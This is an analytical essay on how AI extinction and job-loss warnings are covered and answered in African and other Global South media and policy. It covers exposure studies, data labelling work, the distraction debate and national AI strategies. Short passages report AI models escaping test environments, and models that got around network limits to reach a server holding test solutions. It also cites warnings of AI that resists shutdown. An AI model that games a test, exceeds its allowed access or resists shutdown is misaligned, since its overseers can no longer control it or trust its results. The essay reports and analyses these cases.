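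The original warning also included advice for individuals. The Axios article included the suggestion that some jobs are so vulnerable that people should reflect on their career path now. An editor who leads with this advice is choosing one part of the original message.

The part of the warning that is left out can undermine the advice. Readers told only to "learn a skill" don't find out that Anthropic, one of the companies building the technology, thinks skills might not be enough. Its framework includes the possibility that AI becomes a general substitute for human labour. In that case, the company warns, realistic combinations of retraining, job matching and help with moving "may fail to deliver a stable, full-employment equilibrium". It would then support regulations to slow the rate at which firms replace people.

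Advice to learn AI skills can help one person and still be poor advice for a country. If one person with an AI assistant can do the work of ten, as in Hinton's example, each of the ten has good reason to become the best user of AI in the office. But if all ten take the same course, nine of them still lose their jobs unless customers want ten times as much work.

The useful skill may also change before people finish learning it. An opinion piece in Semafor recalls that a rush of coding bootcamps followed earlier calls to teach young Africans to program, and that AI then threatened many junior coding jobs. Gates expects most new jobs to demand advanced skills that take years to acquire. allAfrica's *Kenya* (2026), whose writer runs sessions for vocational teachers, argues that mechanics, electricians and solar technicians will need more than manual skill because their working environment is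 changing too.

If McCrory's figures continue to hold and AI mostly makes workers more productive, learning to use it is sensible, and readers lose little when a story leaves out basic income. If Amodei's darker scenario comes true, readers will have spent years preparing individually for a problem that needed a collective response. Reporters can't determine which will happen, but they could mention that the advice depends on it.

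### How exposed are jobs in poorer countries?

Economists estimate a job's *exposure* to AI by listing its tasks and judging which ones AI could do or speed up. Exposure isn't a forecast of job losses, since an employer may find AI too expensive or use the time saved to get more work done.

In 2023 the International Labour Organization (ILO), the UN agency for work, published *Generative AI and Jobs*, an influential study by Gmyrek, Berg and Bescond. It separated jobs that AI could largely automate from jobs in which AI could help with some tasks. The first group made up an estimated 5.5% of employment in high-income countries and only 0.4% in low-income ones. The figures for the second group were much closer, at 13.4% and 10.4%. In low-income countries, about 26 people have a job that AI could assist for every person whose job it could largely automate. In high-income countries, the ratio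 is between two and three to one.

The IMF uses a broader definition and gets higher numbers with the same pattern. *Gen-AI* (Cazzaniga et al., 2024) puts the exposed share at about 60% of jobs in advanced economies, 40% in emerging markets and 26% in low-income countries. Georgieva's 40% is a world average, so a headline that applies it to one of the poorest countries exaggerates the effect there.

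On these figures, a forecast about American office workers does not describe the typical worker in Malawi or Chad, and "learn to use AI" suits more people there than "prepare for mass unemployment". Caribou, a research group, chose five sectors for its interviews with 332 young people in seven African countries: education, health care, very small businesses, farming and outsourced business services. These sectors give a similar impression, since only the last consists mainly of the office work that worries Amodei.

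But a small share of all jobs can be a larger share of the jobs graduates want. Suppose that formal office jobs make up only 5% of a poor country's employment. If the 0.4% of jobs that AI could largely automate are all office jobs, they would be about one in twelve of them. That would matter much more to university students than to farmers, and students are also the people most likely to read an article about Amodei. Nigeria, Kenya and India are richer than the low-income group and probably have more exposed jobs.

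The ILO figures also reflect what GPT-4 could do in 2023, before companies could hand whole projects to AI agents. Exposure counts only existing jobs, so it misses jobs that are never created, as in Olubiyi's supermarket that opens with half the staff.

Even actual job losses could be hard to see. Anthropic proposes the unemployment rate as the main trigger for government action, with wages and underemployment as further signals. This trigger works best where people who lose a job can afford to be unemployed. According to the policy brief *What Anthropic's AI Jobs Study Misses in the Global South*, disruption in poorer countries is more likely to appear as lower pay, shorter hours and a move into informal work. A dismissed clerk in Lagos who starts selling phone credit counts as employed. So a stable unemployment rate in Nigeria would be much weaker evidence against Amodei's warning than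 McCrory's figures are in the US.

### Call centres and data labelling

Outsourced work is the clearest exception to the idea that poorer countries have more time. When an American bank replaces its telephone support with AI, workers in Bengaluru, Manila or Nairobi may lose their jobs. Unreliable electricity and slow local adoption don't protect them, because the bank's decision depends on conditions in its home market. Hinton's remark about call centres applies at least as directly to a worker in India as to one in Canada, and the Indian papers were right to keep it.

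Amodei's remedies, by contrast, would not help the worker in Manila, who would not be covered by American wage insurance or an American basic income. Local journalists could write a strong story by asking their government what it plans to do when a foreign client cancels a contract, or whether countries that lose the work should receive a share of any tax on AI companies.

AI also creates outsourced work, such as labelling images, rating chatbot answers and writing examples for models to learn from. Africa Uncensored found, in an investigation published by the Pulitzer Center, that LinkedIn in South Africa shows hundreds and sometimes thousands of advertisements for "AI tutors" and "AI trainers" from a single platform, Mindrift. The investigators warn that the job market only looks busy. The work consists of small separate tasks, so the number of postings can overstate the number of steady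 jobs. A graduate who has just read that AI skills mean survival could still easily take the advertisements as proof.

This is also where advice to learn skills leaves out the most. The problem for many data workers is how companies treat them, not a lack of skills. *Invisible Workers, Visible Harms*, a report on data workers in South Asia, Southeast Asia and sub-Saharan Africa, recommends fair employment protections, health standards for dangerous work such as viewing violent material, and binding international rules. Without such rules, a company can move the work to whichever country has the weakest requirements, a problem that online courses can't solve.

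### AI in schools

The leading researchers' best-known comments about students concern jobs. Hinton observed that companies were starting to use AI for work that used to attract recent graduates, and News Express reported his remark to Nigerian readers. If entry-level office jobs disappear, a degree loses part of its value even if the teaching is good. Whether students learn less when a chatbot does their work is a separate worry, and evidence about one is little help in judging the other.

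Iroche raises a Nigerian version of the second worry in his column. He writes that a student who can't weigh evidence will struggle to challenge a wrong answer from AI, and that a graduate without basic statistics may accept an impressive analysis with obvious flaws. He wants schools to protect students' intellectual independence and reward them for spotting unreliable answers. This makes literacy and numeracy more important, but much of the "learn a tech skill" advice leaves them out.

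The hopeful coverage starts from a shortage of teachers. In a school with one teacher for eighty children, or none for physics, the alternative to a chatbot may be no help at all. NigerianEye's article on Gates lists education among the services that AI could improve, alongside health care and farming. Teachers in Sierra Leone have already used an AI chatbot to prepare lessons across the curriculum. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella's *How People Use ChatGPT* found from users' conversations in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan that the chatbot serves more as everyday help with education, health and language than as an office tool. It also found that people increasingly hand the chatbot whole tasks instead of asking for information, which may be progress for a shopkeeper but is what critics fear pupils will do with their essays.

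Two experiments suggest that both kinds of coverage can be right. In *Generative AI Can Harm Learning* (2024), Bastani and colleagues gave Turkish secondary-school students GPT-4 while they practised mathematics. Students who used an ordinary chatbot scored 48% higher in practice, but in a later exam without it they scored 17% lower than students who had never had it. A version that gave hints instead of answers raised practice scores even more and largely avoided the harm.

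In Edo State in Nigeria, De Simone and colleagues at the World Bank tested six weeks of after-school English lessons in which students used a chatbot with a teacher's guidance. *From Chalkboards to Chatbots* (2025) reports gains of about 0.3 standard deviations, a large effect for such a short programme. The comparison group had no extra lessons, so some of the improvement may have come from the additional time with a teacher rather than the chatbot. The result is encouraging for schools that have teachers to guide such lessons, but it is weak support for headlines about AI making up for a shortage of teachers.

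## The objection that extinction warnings distract from present harms

Dismissed call-centre workers and badly treated data labellers are the kind of people critics have in mind when they complain that extinction warnings distract from the harm AI is already doing. Written out as an argument, the complaint goes roughly like this:

1. The public, the press and governments have limited attention to give to AI.
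2. Extinction warnings take some of that attention away from present harms.
3. Those harms fall heavily on the Global South.
4. So people in the Global South who repeat the warnings are serving other people's priorities.

Attention is limited, and the Global South bears a good share of AI's present harms. Most of the dispute is about whether extinction warnings take attention away from those harms. Even if they do, it doesn't quite follow that the South should give extinction low priority. Extinction would kill Nigerians and Indians too, so avoiding it would be one of their own priorities unless the risk is negligible or they can do nothing about it.

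### Who makes the objection

The AI Now Institute, an American research group critical of the AI industry, published a detailed version of this objection, Singh and Vale's *Existentially Adverse Outcomes from AI in the Global South*, as a guest essay in its "AI Lexicon" series. The essay cites nothing later than 2021, so it predates the open letters. Singh and Vale were doctoral researchers at European universities and wrote on their own behalf rather than the institute's.

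They don't deny that AI could threaten people's existence, but they object to picturing the threat only as a single catastrophe, such as an asteroid strike or a superintelligence that turns on its makers. They argue that damage can also build up until a population can't survive it, and that this happens sooner to populations that are more exposed and vulnerable. Their examples are autonomous weapons in Libya, chatbots replacing call-centre staff in the Philippines, and the mining and electronic waste that AI requires. They add that researchers in the Global North largely decide which risks get the limited funding.

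Singh and Vale describe these dangers as being as great as those in the usual extinction scenarios, which is hard to accept. Losing an outsourcing industry would be terrible for the Philippines, but it is not comparable to the death of everyone there. Their argument that present dangers deserve more concern is stronger, since a harm already happening can reasonably take priority over a larger one that may never happen.

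Timnit Gebru, an Ethiopian-born computer scientist, goes further and argues that extinction claims are overblown. Democracy Now!'s *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026) reports her view that "what is actually happening is regulatory capture", meaning that companies gain control of the rules meant to restrain them. She accuses Musk, Altman and Amodei of marketing faulty systems as superintelligent while lobbying to regulate themselves. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier version of her argument from 2023, when she called the extinction narrative a diversion by people investing heavily in AI companies.

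The charge that extinction warnings serve AI companies by distracting from present harms fits some of the people who issue them better than others. Hinton no longer works for an AI company, and the 2023 pause letter asked governments to impose a moratorium if AI laboratories did not pause. Amodei runs an AI company, but he has called for a law that lets outsiders block a model. That law could still favour the biggest companies, which can best afford to comply.

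Abeba Birhane, an Ethiopian-born cognitive scientist in Dublin, has focused more on documenting AI's present harms than on disputing warnings of extinction. In her 2020 essay *Algorithmic Colonization of Africa*, she argued that AI tools from the West are often poorly suited to African conditions and hold back local products. This argument is compatible with concern about extinction.

In Nigeria, THISDAY's *Expert Warns Against Geopolitics, Delusions Built Around Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports the views of Mkpe Abang, a technology expert. Abang finds it laughable that profit-seeking companies are proposing to curb their own profits, and points out that Anthropic has announced a $32 billion data centre in Australia. He asks whether Africa should "uncritically consume" a narrative that comes largely from the companies and countries competing to dominate AI.

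Abang also compares the warnings to the fear that computers would fail on 1 January 2000. Little went wrong that month, and he says many people had made money from the panic. But programmers had spent years correcting the date problem, so the warnings about 2000 may have helped prevent failures. The comparison doesn't settle whether the AI warnings are more like a false alarm or describe a real fault that somebody has to fix in time.

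In *The extinction pitch*, published on the website Africa Is a Country, Seymour (2026) calls the warnings "criti-hype", a term for criticism that feeds on hype and adds to it. He accepts that Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger, the Anthropic researchers whose remarks made news that month, believe what they say. But he argues that a language model, like a thermostat, has no goals of its own, and that researchers mistake regular patterns in its output for intentions. In his account, "nothing went rogue" when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, because the models did what they were told.

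This is a weak answer to the warnings. A system that reliably acts to avoid being switched off is equally hard to stop whether or not it has an inner life. In Seymour's own account of the incident, the models were given test problems, worked out that a Hugging Face server held the solutions, and got around the limits on their network access to reach it. They were pursuing an assigned task in a way their operators didn't want, which is close to what the warnings describe. Seymour is more persuasive when he blames OpenAI for sloppy controls.

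The objection also appears in British and American publications. Four days before Seymour's article, the American site The Intercept published Lennard's *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI* (2026). A 2023 editorial in the science journal Nature had argued that people should stop talking about tomorrow's doomsday when AI poses risks today, a position that *Big bang, low bar* criticises as dismissive. An African reader can therefore encounter both the warning and the objection in words that first circulated in Britain or America.

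### Unreal, less urgent, or defined by the wrong people

Critics often conflate the claims that extinction risk is unreal, that it is real but less urgent than present harms, and that it is real but the wrong people have defined it. These claims need different evidence and lead to different advice.

Seymour mostly argues that the risk is unreal, and Gebru comes close to saying the same. If they are right, distraction is a side issue, because the warnings would be false even if they drew no attention away from present harms. Judging whether the risk is real requires evidence about how AI systems behave and how capable they may become. If someone profits from a warning, that is a reason to check it carefully, but it doesn't make the warning false.

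Singh and Vale's case is mainly about urgency, and a UK House of Lords committee took a similar position. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports that the committee thought apocalyptic fears were exaggerated and might distract from more immediate problems, but wouldn't rule out a catastrophe.

Ranking the risks this way requires an estimate of how likely extinction is, and that estimate can change as AI improves. Hubinger put the chance at more than 10% within a decade. Someone who thinks that is ten times too high would still put it at about 1%, which means 80 million expected deaths in a population of eight billion. This figure is as uncertain as Hubinger's estimate, so it shouldn't settle the matter, but it shows that an unlikely risk can still be important. A better argument for putting present harms first is that Kenya's government can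 do more about the treatment of data workers in Nairobi than about a training run in California.

People can object to who defines the risk and still take extinction seriously. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* opposes dismissing existential risk, but it questions why wealthy parties in the North should get to rank it first and asks whose livelihood is at stake. Abang's question about uncritical consumption raises a similar objection. The natural remedy is for more Africans to take part in assessing the risk, which would probably increase discussion of extinction in African newspapers.

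Reporters can easily turn one of these claims into another. In THISDAY's paraphrase, Abang considers the warnings "all hoax". But in the quotation that follows, he accepts that some of AI's risks are serious and uses "hoax" for the mythology around AI, including the idea that mass redundancy is inevitable. Readers who see only the paraphrase will think he denies risks that he accepts, much as readers of some headlines think Hinton is certain of doom.

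### Does extinction news reduce concern about present harms?

For *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), the University of Zurich political scientists Hoes and Gilardi tested the idea directly in three online experiments with 10,800 participants, none of whom took part twice. They recruited 3,000 Americans for the first experiment in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons for the second in May, and 4,800 Americans for the third in June.

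They randomly divided participants into four groups. Three groups each read five news headlines with short opening texts. One group read about AI's existential risks, another about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, and the third about AI's benefits. The fourth group read nothing. The headlines were real, but ChatGPT had rewritten them in the style of the New York Times so that differences in writing style wouldn't affect the answers. Participants then rated how capable AI is of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes are within ten years, and how large their impact would be.

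The table shows how reading the existential headlines changed the average rating, compared with reading nothing. The adjusted P value, in brackets, corrects for the many hypotheses the researchers tested. A low value, usually below 0.05, means that chance alone would rarely produce a difference this large.

| What participants rated | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential risks (scale of 1–5) | +0.28 (below 0.01) | – | +0.25 (0.01) |
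| AI's capability to cause immediate harms (1–5) | +0.18 (below 0.01) | – | +0.12 (0.22) |
| Likelihood of immediate harms (1–10) | – | +0.36 (0.37) | +0.07 (0.71) |
| Impact of immediate harms (1–10) | – | −0.42 (0.051) | +0.11 (0.67) |

The headlines made people see AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, though this effect was less certain when the third study also measured it on a ten-point scale. The headlines didn't consistently reduce concern about immediate harms. In the first study they slightly increased it, perhaps because any bad news about AI made people more worried about AI in general. In every group of the third study, participants thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so.

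The exception is the second study, in which people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms almost half a point lower. The difference just misses the usual threshold for statistical significance. It fits the distraction argument, since bias may look minor beside the end of humanity. But the effect disappeared in the larger third study, so it was probably chance. It could also be a British reaction, because only the second study included Britons. The title's "do not distract" is a little stronger than the article's conclusion that there is no consistent evidence of distraction.

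Ratings are also a lenient test, because a participant can give both kinds of risk nine out of ten, while an editor with one free page has to choose. Hoes and Gilardi also asked participants to rank risks and to rate the importance of other social issues, which comes closer to forcing a choice, but they base their main conclusion on the separate ratings. The experiments measured reactions to five headlines read in one sitting, so they can't show what happens after months of coverage.

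The biggest limitation for this subject is that every participant lived in the United States or Britain. People in Ghana or India can probably also worry about two things at once, so I expect a similar result there, but the American and British figures don't measure opinion in those countries. Someone who has just lost a job to a chatbot may find an extinction headline irrelevant, or more believable than a comfortable office worker would.

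The warnings also take little space from other harms in African newspapers. Across 27 countries, existential risks appeared in only about 7% of articles that reported harms, and Africa had the lowest share. An editor in Lagos who dropped such a story might just as well replace it with one about a phone launch as with an investigation of data workers.

### Money, expertise and officials' time

The argument is more plausible for institutions than for individuals. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the Zurich experiments are evidence against distraction in individuals but do not show what happens to political agendas, funding, expertise and regulators' attention. The same review cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI can obscure documented harms.

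Swoboda and colleagues examined the institutional version of this objection. They broke it into claims that talk of existential risk increases investment in AI, lets technology executives dominate policy debates, lets companies steer discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to legislate for the future rather than the present. They found little support for any of them. For example, ChatGPT's success is a simpler explanation for the investment boom. California's governor signed several bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risks, the opposite of what we would expect if the objection were right.

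One of the seven researchers works at the Future of Life Institute, which organised two of the best-known open letters, so the group isn't neutral. They do concede that some trade-offs are possible. For instance, removing bias from training data may do nothing to stop a superintelligence.

The evidence against this objection comes mostly from rich countries, which have enough people to work on several problems at once. California, for example, has enough legislative staff to write a deepfake bill and a catastrophic-risk bill in the same year. In a ministry where only three people understand AI, a week of preparing for a summit on frontier AI takes time away from enforcing the data protection law. Distraction could therefore be a real problem in a small African government even though it hardly shows up in American surveys. Comparing how such ministries used their staff time and money before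 and after 2023 would test this much better than studying more headlines.

The two kinds of work can also overlap. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that present harms can worsen existential risks. For example, a government that can't stop election deepfakes will probably struggle to agree on difficult decisions in an emergency. When this is true, money spent on present harms also makes a catastrophe less likely.

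### Six reasons for the Global South to care

In *Why Global South Countries Need to Care About Highly Capable AI*, Abungu, Iradukunda and colleagues (2024) agree with the critics that poverty, conflict and weak institutions take up much of the attention and money in these countries. But they argue that the same weaknesses would make advanced AI especially dangerous there. By "highly capable AI" they mean systems that do economically valuable work at least as well as people, which they expected within five to ten years.

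The Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank, published the paper. Three of its five authors have ties to the ILINA Program, a Kenyan research group on AI safety that Cecil Abungu coordinates, so the paper's view of what the South should fear does not come only from the North.

Many Southern economies have grown by selling cheap labour. AI threatens the office work outsourced to them, and better robots could let Northern companies bring factories home too. Rich countries would also lose jobs, but they and China would own most of the systems and keep most of the profits. Singh and Vale make nearly the same argument to support the opposite priority.

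**Armed conflict.** Autonomous weapons let a side fight with fewer deaths among its own soldiers. They could also let small groups carry out large attacks that are hard to trace. Abungu and colleagues argue that high prices won't necessarily keep militias from getting AI weapons, because foreign backers already supply weapons to the warring sides in Sudan, armed groups adapt commercial drones, and prices fall.

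A dictator needs people to watch, censor and sometimes shoot others, and those people may refuse. AI agents could watch dissidents around the clock without objecting. Courts and data protection authorities in many African and Global South countries are too weak to prevent this, and there are already reports of AI surveillance of journalists and activists in Uganda and Zimbabwe.

Surveys have found that people in Brazil, India and South Africa trust AI more than people in richer countries do, which may make them easier for AI to manipulate. The paper also points to low literacy, citing figures from the website of a safari company's charity. This argument is less convincing because people who can't read have less contact with written chatbots, although voice assistants could change that.

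AI models learn mainly from text that over-represents the West, and the people who rate the models' answers or write their principles bring their own values. If businesses and governments everywhere adopt these systems, Western norms may spread with them. Abungu and colleagues doubt that further training on local data would change much, but offer little evidence.

Developers can't yet reliably give an AI system the goals they intend, so the paper, like Hinton, warns of systems that seek power and resist shutdown, possibly to the point of human extinction. It adds that deaths in the Global South from a technology that mainly benefits the North would be especially unjust, and that extinction would violate the duty to future generations found in many Southern traditions. The only example it cites of that duty is from a 1955 work on southern Africa. This is weak evidence for a claim about the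 whole Global South, but it suggests a reason to fear extinction that didn't come from Silicon Valley.

The same AI system can't both obey its owner, as a dictatorship would require, and disobey, as the extinction scenario assumes. But a government that doesn't know which kind of system it will face has reason to prepare for both.

Only the last of these reasons is an extinction warning. The others are larger versions of harms that the critics already care about, so a reader who thinks extinction is impossible could reject that one and still accept the other five. A critic could reply that the case then doesn't need future systems, because if surveillance in Uganda is the problem, Ugandans should fight it now.

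Abungu and colleagues answer that rules a country makes later for its own territory may not work, because users can get around a block with a virtual private network and the data centres may be abroad. So they want Southern governments to influence the systems while companies are still building them. Governments could appoint expert groups on highly capable AI, include it in national policy, and form coalitions to press the companies and Western states. The paper makes a good case that the South has a lot to lose, but gives much less explanation of why a company in San Francisco would listen to such a coalition. If the coalition has no leverage over the company, the critics' advice to work on problems closer to home looks stronger.

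### What African researchers and commentators think

African groups that work on AI safety mostly refuse to choose between present and future dangers. *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (Segun, Adams and colleagues, 2025) has 25 authors from the Global Center on AI Governance, the University of Cape Town, a Ghanaian university and other institutions. Abungu is one of them, so some of the same people work on both extinction and everyday harms.

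Some experts on AI in Africa use "safety" to cover much more than it usually does in Silicon Valley. The University of Cape Town's *AI Safety in Africa* (2025) discusses errors that users of African languages are more likely to encounter, and the energy and water that data centres take from communities already short of both. It also reports Samuel Segun's concern that automation could cut off Africa's path to development through outsourcing. It stresses that these risks are not hypothetical. Experts at a roundtable summarised in Digital Watch's *Toward Collective Action* worried about foreign companies extracting data without local benefit, dependence on imported systems, and disinformation against female politicians. They also wanted AI safety institutes in Africa.

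Segun's colleagues take loss of control seriously too. The Global Center on AI Governance's *How Should Africa Respond to the Growing Power of Artificial Intelligence (AI)?* (2025), an event notice, cites Hinton's remark that the risk is between 1% and 99%. Without trying to narrow that range, it argues that AI is advancing fast whatever the number is, and that Africa must not be left out of the debate. The notice accepts the complaint that the wrong people have been defining the risk, and treats it as a reason for Africans to join the debate.

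Journalists have begun to put the question to Africans directly. On 24 September 2026, the same day as THISDAY's report on Abang, the Nigerian technology site TechCabal published *Could AI threaten humanity?* (Adoyi, 2026), a long feature in which eight Africans weigh whether AI could become a threat to humanity, "potentially even to the point of killing us all". Eight people can't represent a continent, but a feature like this gives readers African judgements of the risk, which they don't get from an agency report on an American's resignation. Its question is whether the danger is real, so someone who believes it is but puts surveillance or lost jobs first has to volunteer that.

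Opinions in South African commentary vary widely and can change. Stephen Grootes, in a Daily Maverick column on allAfrica's *South Africa* (2026), had tried not to worry about AI scare stories, but began to reconsider in August after AI models escaped from their test environments. He expects the first real threat to creep up on people rather than come as a sudden takeover, and he is uneasy about banks, cybersecurity and people's complete reliance on their devices. In the Mail & Guardian, Ohemeng-Boamah (2026) asked in *Should humans control autonomous AI?* whether human oversight and global rules can keep up with AI that improves itself. President Cyril Ramaphosa has raised job losses, surveillance and loss of control in the same speech, according to a report from the Johannesburg site Scrolla on allAfrica's *South Africa* (2026).

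In *AI is advancing faster than our plans to manage its consequences*, the South African AI researcher Rosman (2026) says he thinks governments are dangerously underestimating how quickly AI could automate cognitive work. He wants South Africa to stress-test its economic policies and build its own capacity to evaluate AI systems. His proposal could appeal to both sides, because the same evaluators could check whether a model gives bad medical advice in Zulu and whether it tries to get around its restrictions. South Africans would also no longer have to rely on either Amodei's or Gebru's account of how capable the model is.

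## What reaches national strategies and diplomatic positions

South Africa's government had already proposed a National AI Safety Institute, similar to the evaluators Rosman wants, in the draft AI policy it published in April 2026. The minister withdrew the whole draft about two weeks later. Such documents matter because officials are unlikely to assign staff or a budget to a danger they haven't written down. African governments write little about extinction or loss of control in their domestic AI plans, but several have signed international statements that are much closer to the researchers' warnings.

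### A search for five terms

A quick way to look for the warnings is to search a document for "extinction", "existential", "catastrophic", "loss of control" and "frontier". Each result needs reading in context, because the search only matches words.

The most important document for the continent is the *Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2024) of the African Union (AU), an organisation of 55 African states. The AU's Executive Council adopted it in Accra in July 2024, more than a year after the extinction statement. Ministers and officials signed a shorter text in Kigali in April 2025, which AI Expo Africa's *Africa Declaration on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reproduces in full. The signatories are the AU, the intergovernmental alliance Smart Africa and 52 countries, but not the Democratic Republic of the Congo or Tanzania.

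The withdrawn South African text is the Department of Communications and Digital Technologies' *Draft South Africa National Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy* (2026). The table covers its first eight chapters, which set out the problem, the vision, the new institutions and the approach to risk.

| Document | The five terms | Closest remedy to what the researchers want | Jobs, skills and data |
|---|---|---|---|
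| AU strategy, July 2024 | "Existential" once; "frontier" only inside a web address in a footnote | The AU Commission leads Africa's part in global debates; an ethics board reviews large new AI systems | About 16 of 63 pages on using AI and building skills, data and computing, against two on safety and security |
| Africa Declaration, April 2025 | None | A panel of African scientists studies risks and opportunities | Most of the text, including a $60 billion investment fund |
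| South African draft, April 2026, chapters 1–8 | None | A National AI Safety Institute writes guidelines and works with similar bodies abroad | Job creation is in the vision, and skills are the first of six "pillars" |

The AU strategy uses the word "existential" only once, on page 58, in a section about African participation in global governance. The drafters ask the AU Commission, the organisation's executive arm, to lead Africa's part in debates about AI governance and "future planetary and existential risks of AI". They don't explain what these risks are or how likely they are, and they cite nobody. They then propose a coordination body, training for diplomats, workshops to agree on common positions, and bids to host international events. All of these would help Africans take part in these debates, but the strategy gives them no position on existential risk to argue for.

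The strategy's list of the main risks of AI in Africa also omits existential risk. It includes emissions and water use, bias, privacy, lost jobs, gender inequality, disinformation and the misuse of indigenous knowledge.

The two pages on "AI Safety and Security" are mostly about other things too. The drafters describe safe and secure systems as ones that unauthorised people can't access and that suffer no data breaches. Researchers at a frontier laboratory would call this security, and use "safety" for whether the system itself does what people want. Anyone who counted mentions of "AI safety" in African policy would therefore find plenty, but could easily mistake them for concern about how AI systems behave.

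In the section's most alarming scenario, an AI system wrongly predicts a war, one side raises its level of threat in response, and the other side does the same. This could plausibly lead to disaster even if the AI has no goals of its own.

The AU strategy proposes an independent regional board to review applications from research groups seeking to develop "novel, large-scale AI systems" with significant effects on African societies. Read literally, this would be a form of prior approval for powerful AI, proposed more than two years before Amodei called for compulsory outside testing that could block a model. But a board appointed by the AU can't stop a company from training a model in California, and the strategy doesn't explain whether the board could keep such a model off the African market.

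These documents barely mention extinction, but that is only weak evidence that their drafters think it impossible. A national or continental AI strategy mainly lists things a government's own ministries should do, such as training teachers, while the researchers' warnings mostly call for action by American and Chinese companies and their governments. Kenya's education ministry, for example, can't slow down OpenAI. It makes sense that the AU's one reference to extinction is in the chapter on diplomacy, because diplomacy is how an African government could do something about the problem.

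### National plans

South Africa's draft begins from the fear of falling behind. Its vision is "AI for inclusive economic growth, job creation, cost reduction, and a developing Africa". The drafters accept that AI may displace workers in finance, farming, mining and logistics, and they propose research on which jobs are at risk, retraining, and short courses for unemployed people. They also argue both sides of data sovereignty, meaning a country's control over data about its own people and institutions. They suggest using foreign cloud companies to spare the strained electricity supply, then present the opposing view that this would expose sensitive South African data.

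The proposed institutions suggest that the drafters had harms to individuals in mind. They wanted an ethics board, a regulator, an ombudsperson to hear complaints about automated decisions, and an insurance fund modelled on the country's Road Accident Fund. The fund would compensate people harmed by AI when it is hard to determine who is liable. That could help someone misdiagnosed by a faulty medical system, but compensation would not address a catastrophe that few people survived.

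The safety institute could have dealt with larger dangers. It was meant to advance the science of AI safety with similar bodies abroad, some of which test frontier models for dangerous abilities. But the draft doesn't require anyone to act on the results of such tests, so the institute's usefulness against loss of control would have depended on powers South Africa had not yet given it.

The South African draft policy document cites Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio for a 2015 Nature article they wrote with Yann LeCun, which the drafters use to explain deep learning, the technique behind most modern AI. The draft therefore treats two of the leading signers of the extinction statement as authorities on how the technology works, but leaves out their view that it might kill everyone.

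The law firm DLA Piper's commentary, *The Withdrawal of South Africa's Draft Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), notes that the draft lasted barely two weeks. The minister withdrew it on 26 April after journalists found that its reference list included works that don't exist, apparently invented by an AI system. The Nature article is real, but the episode shows why tracing ideas through footnotes requires checking that each source exists and supports the point.

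Speeches can raise risks that policy documents leave out. President Ramaphosa has publicly raised loss of control, although the phrase doesn't appear in any of those eight chapters. A speech is quicker to write and needs less agreement between departments, so it may show a leader's concern long before a ministry has a plan.

Kenya's plan has similar priorities to South Africa's. The contents page of the Government of Kenya's *Kenya Artificial Intelligence Strategy 2025-2030* (2025) lists about one page on "Key AI Concerns in Kenya", before the section on AI's strategic importance. The summary in the OECD's *Kenya Artificial Intelligence Strategy 2025–2030* (2026) lists the priorities as infrastructure, data, research, talent, governance, investment and ethics. News Trends' *Kenya unveils bold artificial intelligence strategy to lead Africa's tech future* quotes a commitment to "robust data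 sovereignty". The page on concerns could include a sentence about losing control of AI, but these headings show that the subject isn't one of the plan's main purposes.

Nigeria's draft strategy of August 2024 also focuses on infrastructure, a local AI industry, wider use of AI, ethics and governance. As with Kenya, this list of priorities is much weaker evidence than a search of the full text would be.

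Unlike the AU's strategy, India's AI governance guidelines of November 2025 list loss of control among the risks of AI. They describe it as a possible disruption to public order and safety, which is far milder than the end of humanity, and recommend human oversight, voluntary measures and existing laws rather than a new AI law. One of their seven principles is "Innovation over Restraint", which would make the Indian government reluctant to support a general slowdown.

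The AI bill that Brazil's Senate passed in December 2024 would regulate AI mainly by how people use it. It would ban some uses, including autonomous weapons and the scoring of citizens by public authorities, and place extra duties on high-risk systems. The weapons ban is strict, but it limits what people may do with AI rather than how capable a general-purpose system may become, so it only partly addresses warnings about loss of control.

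### How an idea gets into a policy document

Newspapers, foreign donors, scientific reports and other governments' documents could all bring a warning to the people who draft policy. Similar wording isn't enough to show which of these mattered. For example, the AU strategy's demand for human control sounds much like the researchers' letters. The AU drafters took it from a 2021 resolution by the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights, which asked states to maintain human control over AI and make this a human rights principle. The commission adopted the resolution two years before the pause letter, so the letter can't have been the source.

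The clearest case of borrowing is the AU's list of threats, which closely follows the summary of the UK government's *Safety and security risks of generative artificial intelligence to 2025 (Annex B)*. A footnote in the AU's safety section cites the annex. Both documents divide the risks into digital threats, threats to political systems and societies, and physical threats. Both also begin the digital threats with cyber-attacks, fraud, scams, impersonation and child sexual abuse images, in the same order.

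The AU drafters changed the list to suit their own concerns. They added illegal surveillance and gender-based violence that technology makes easier. They also added military systems, which the British authors had deliberately excluded.

But the AU's list leaves out the annex's warning that generative AI could help violent groups gather knowledge for chemical, biological and radiological attacks. That warning appears further down in the annex but not in the summary at the top, which is the part the AU's list resembles. The drafters may have considered the warning and rejected it, but a simpler explanation is that they worked from the summary.

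The AU drafters could also have cited the report's main paper, *Frontier AI*, the UK government's discussion paper for the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park. It discusses harms to society, misuse and "loss of control", according to the UK government's *Prime Minister calls for global responsibility to take AI risks seriously*. Bengio and Paul Christiano were among the experts who commented on it. Christiano's forecast of even odds for humanity reached readers in Benin in 2026. The word "frontier" appears in the AU strategy only because the footnote's web address contains the main paper's title.

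So the report that the AU's drafters used did discuss loss of control, but not in the annex they cited. They probably found the annex more useful because it describes concrete crimes and threats that a government can prepare for. But the British annex covers risks only up to 2025, and the AU's strategy runs from 2025 to 2030. The annex's judgement that generative AI was unlikely to fully automate hacking by 2025, for example, was never meant to guide a government through the following five years. The AU plans a review in 2027, which would be a natural time to replace the list.

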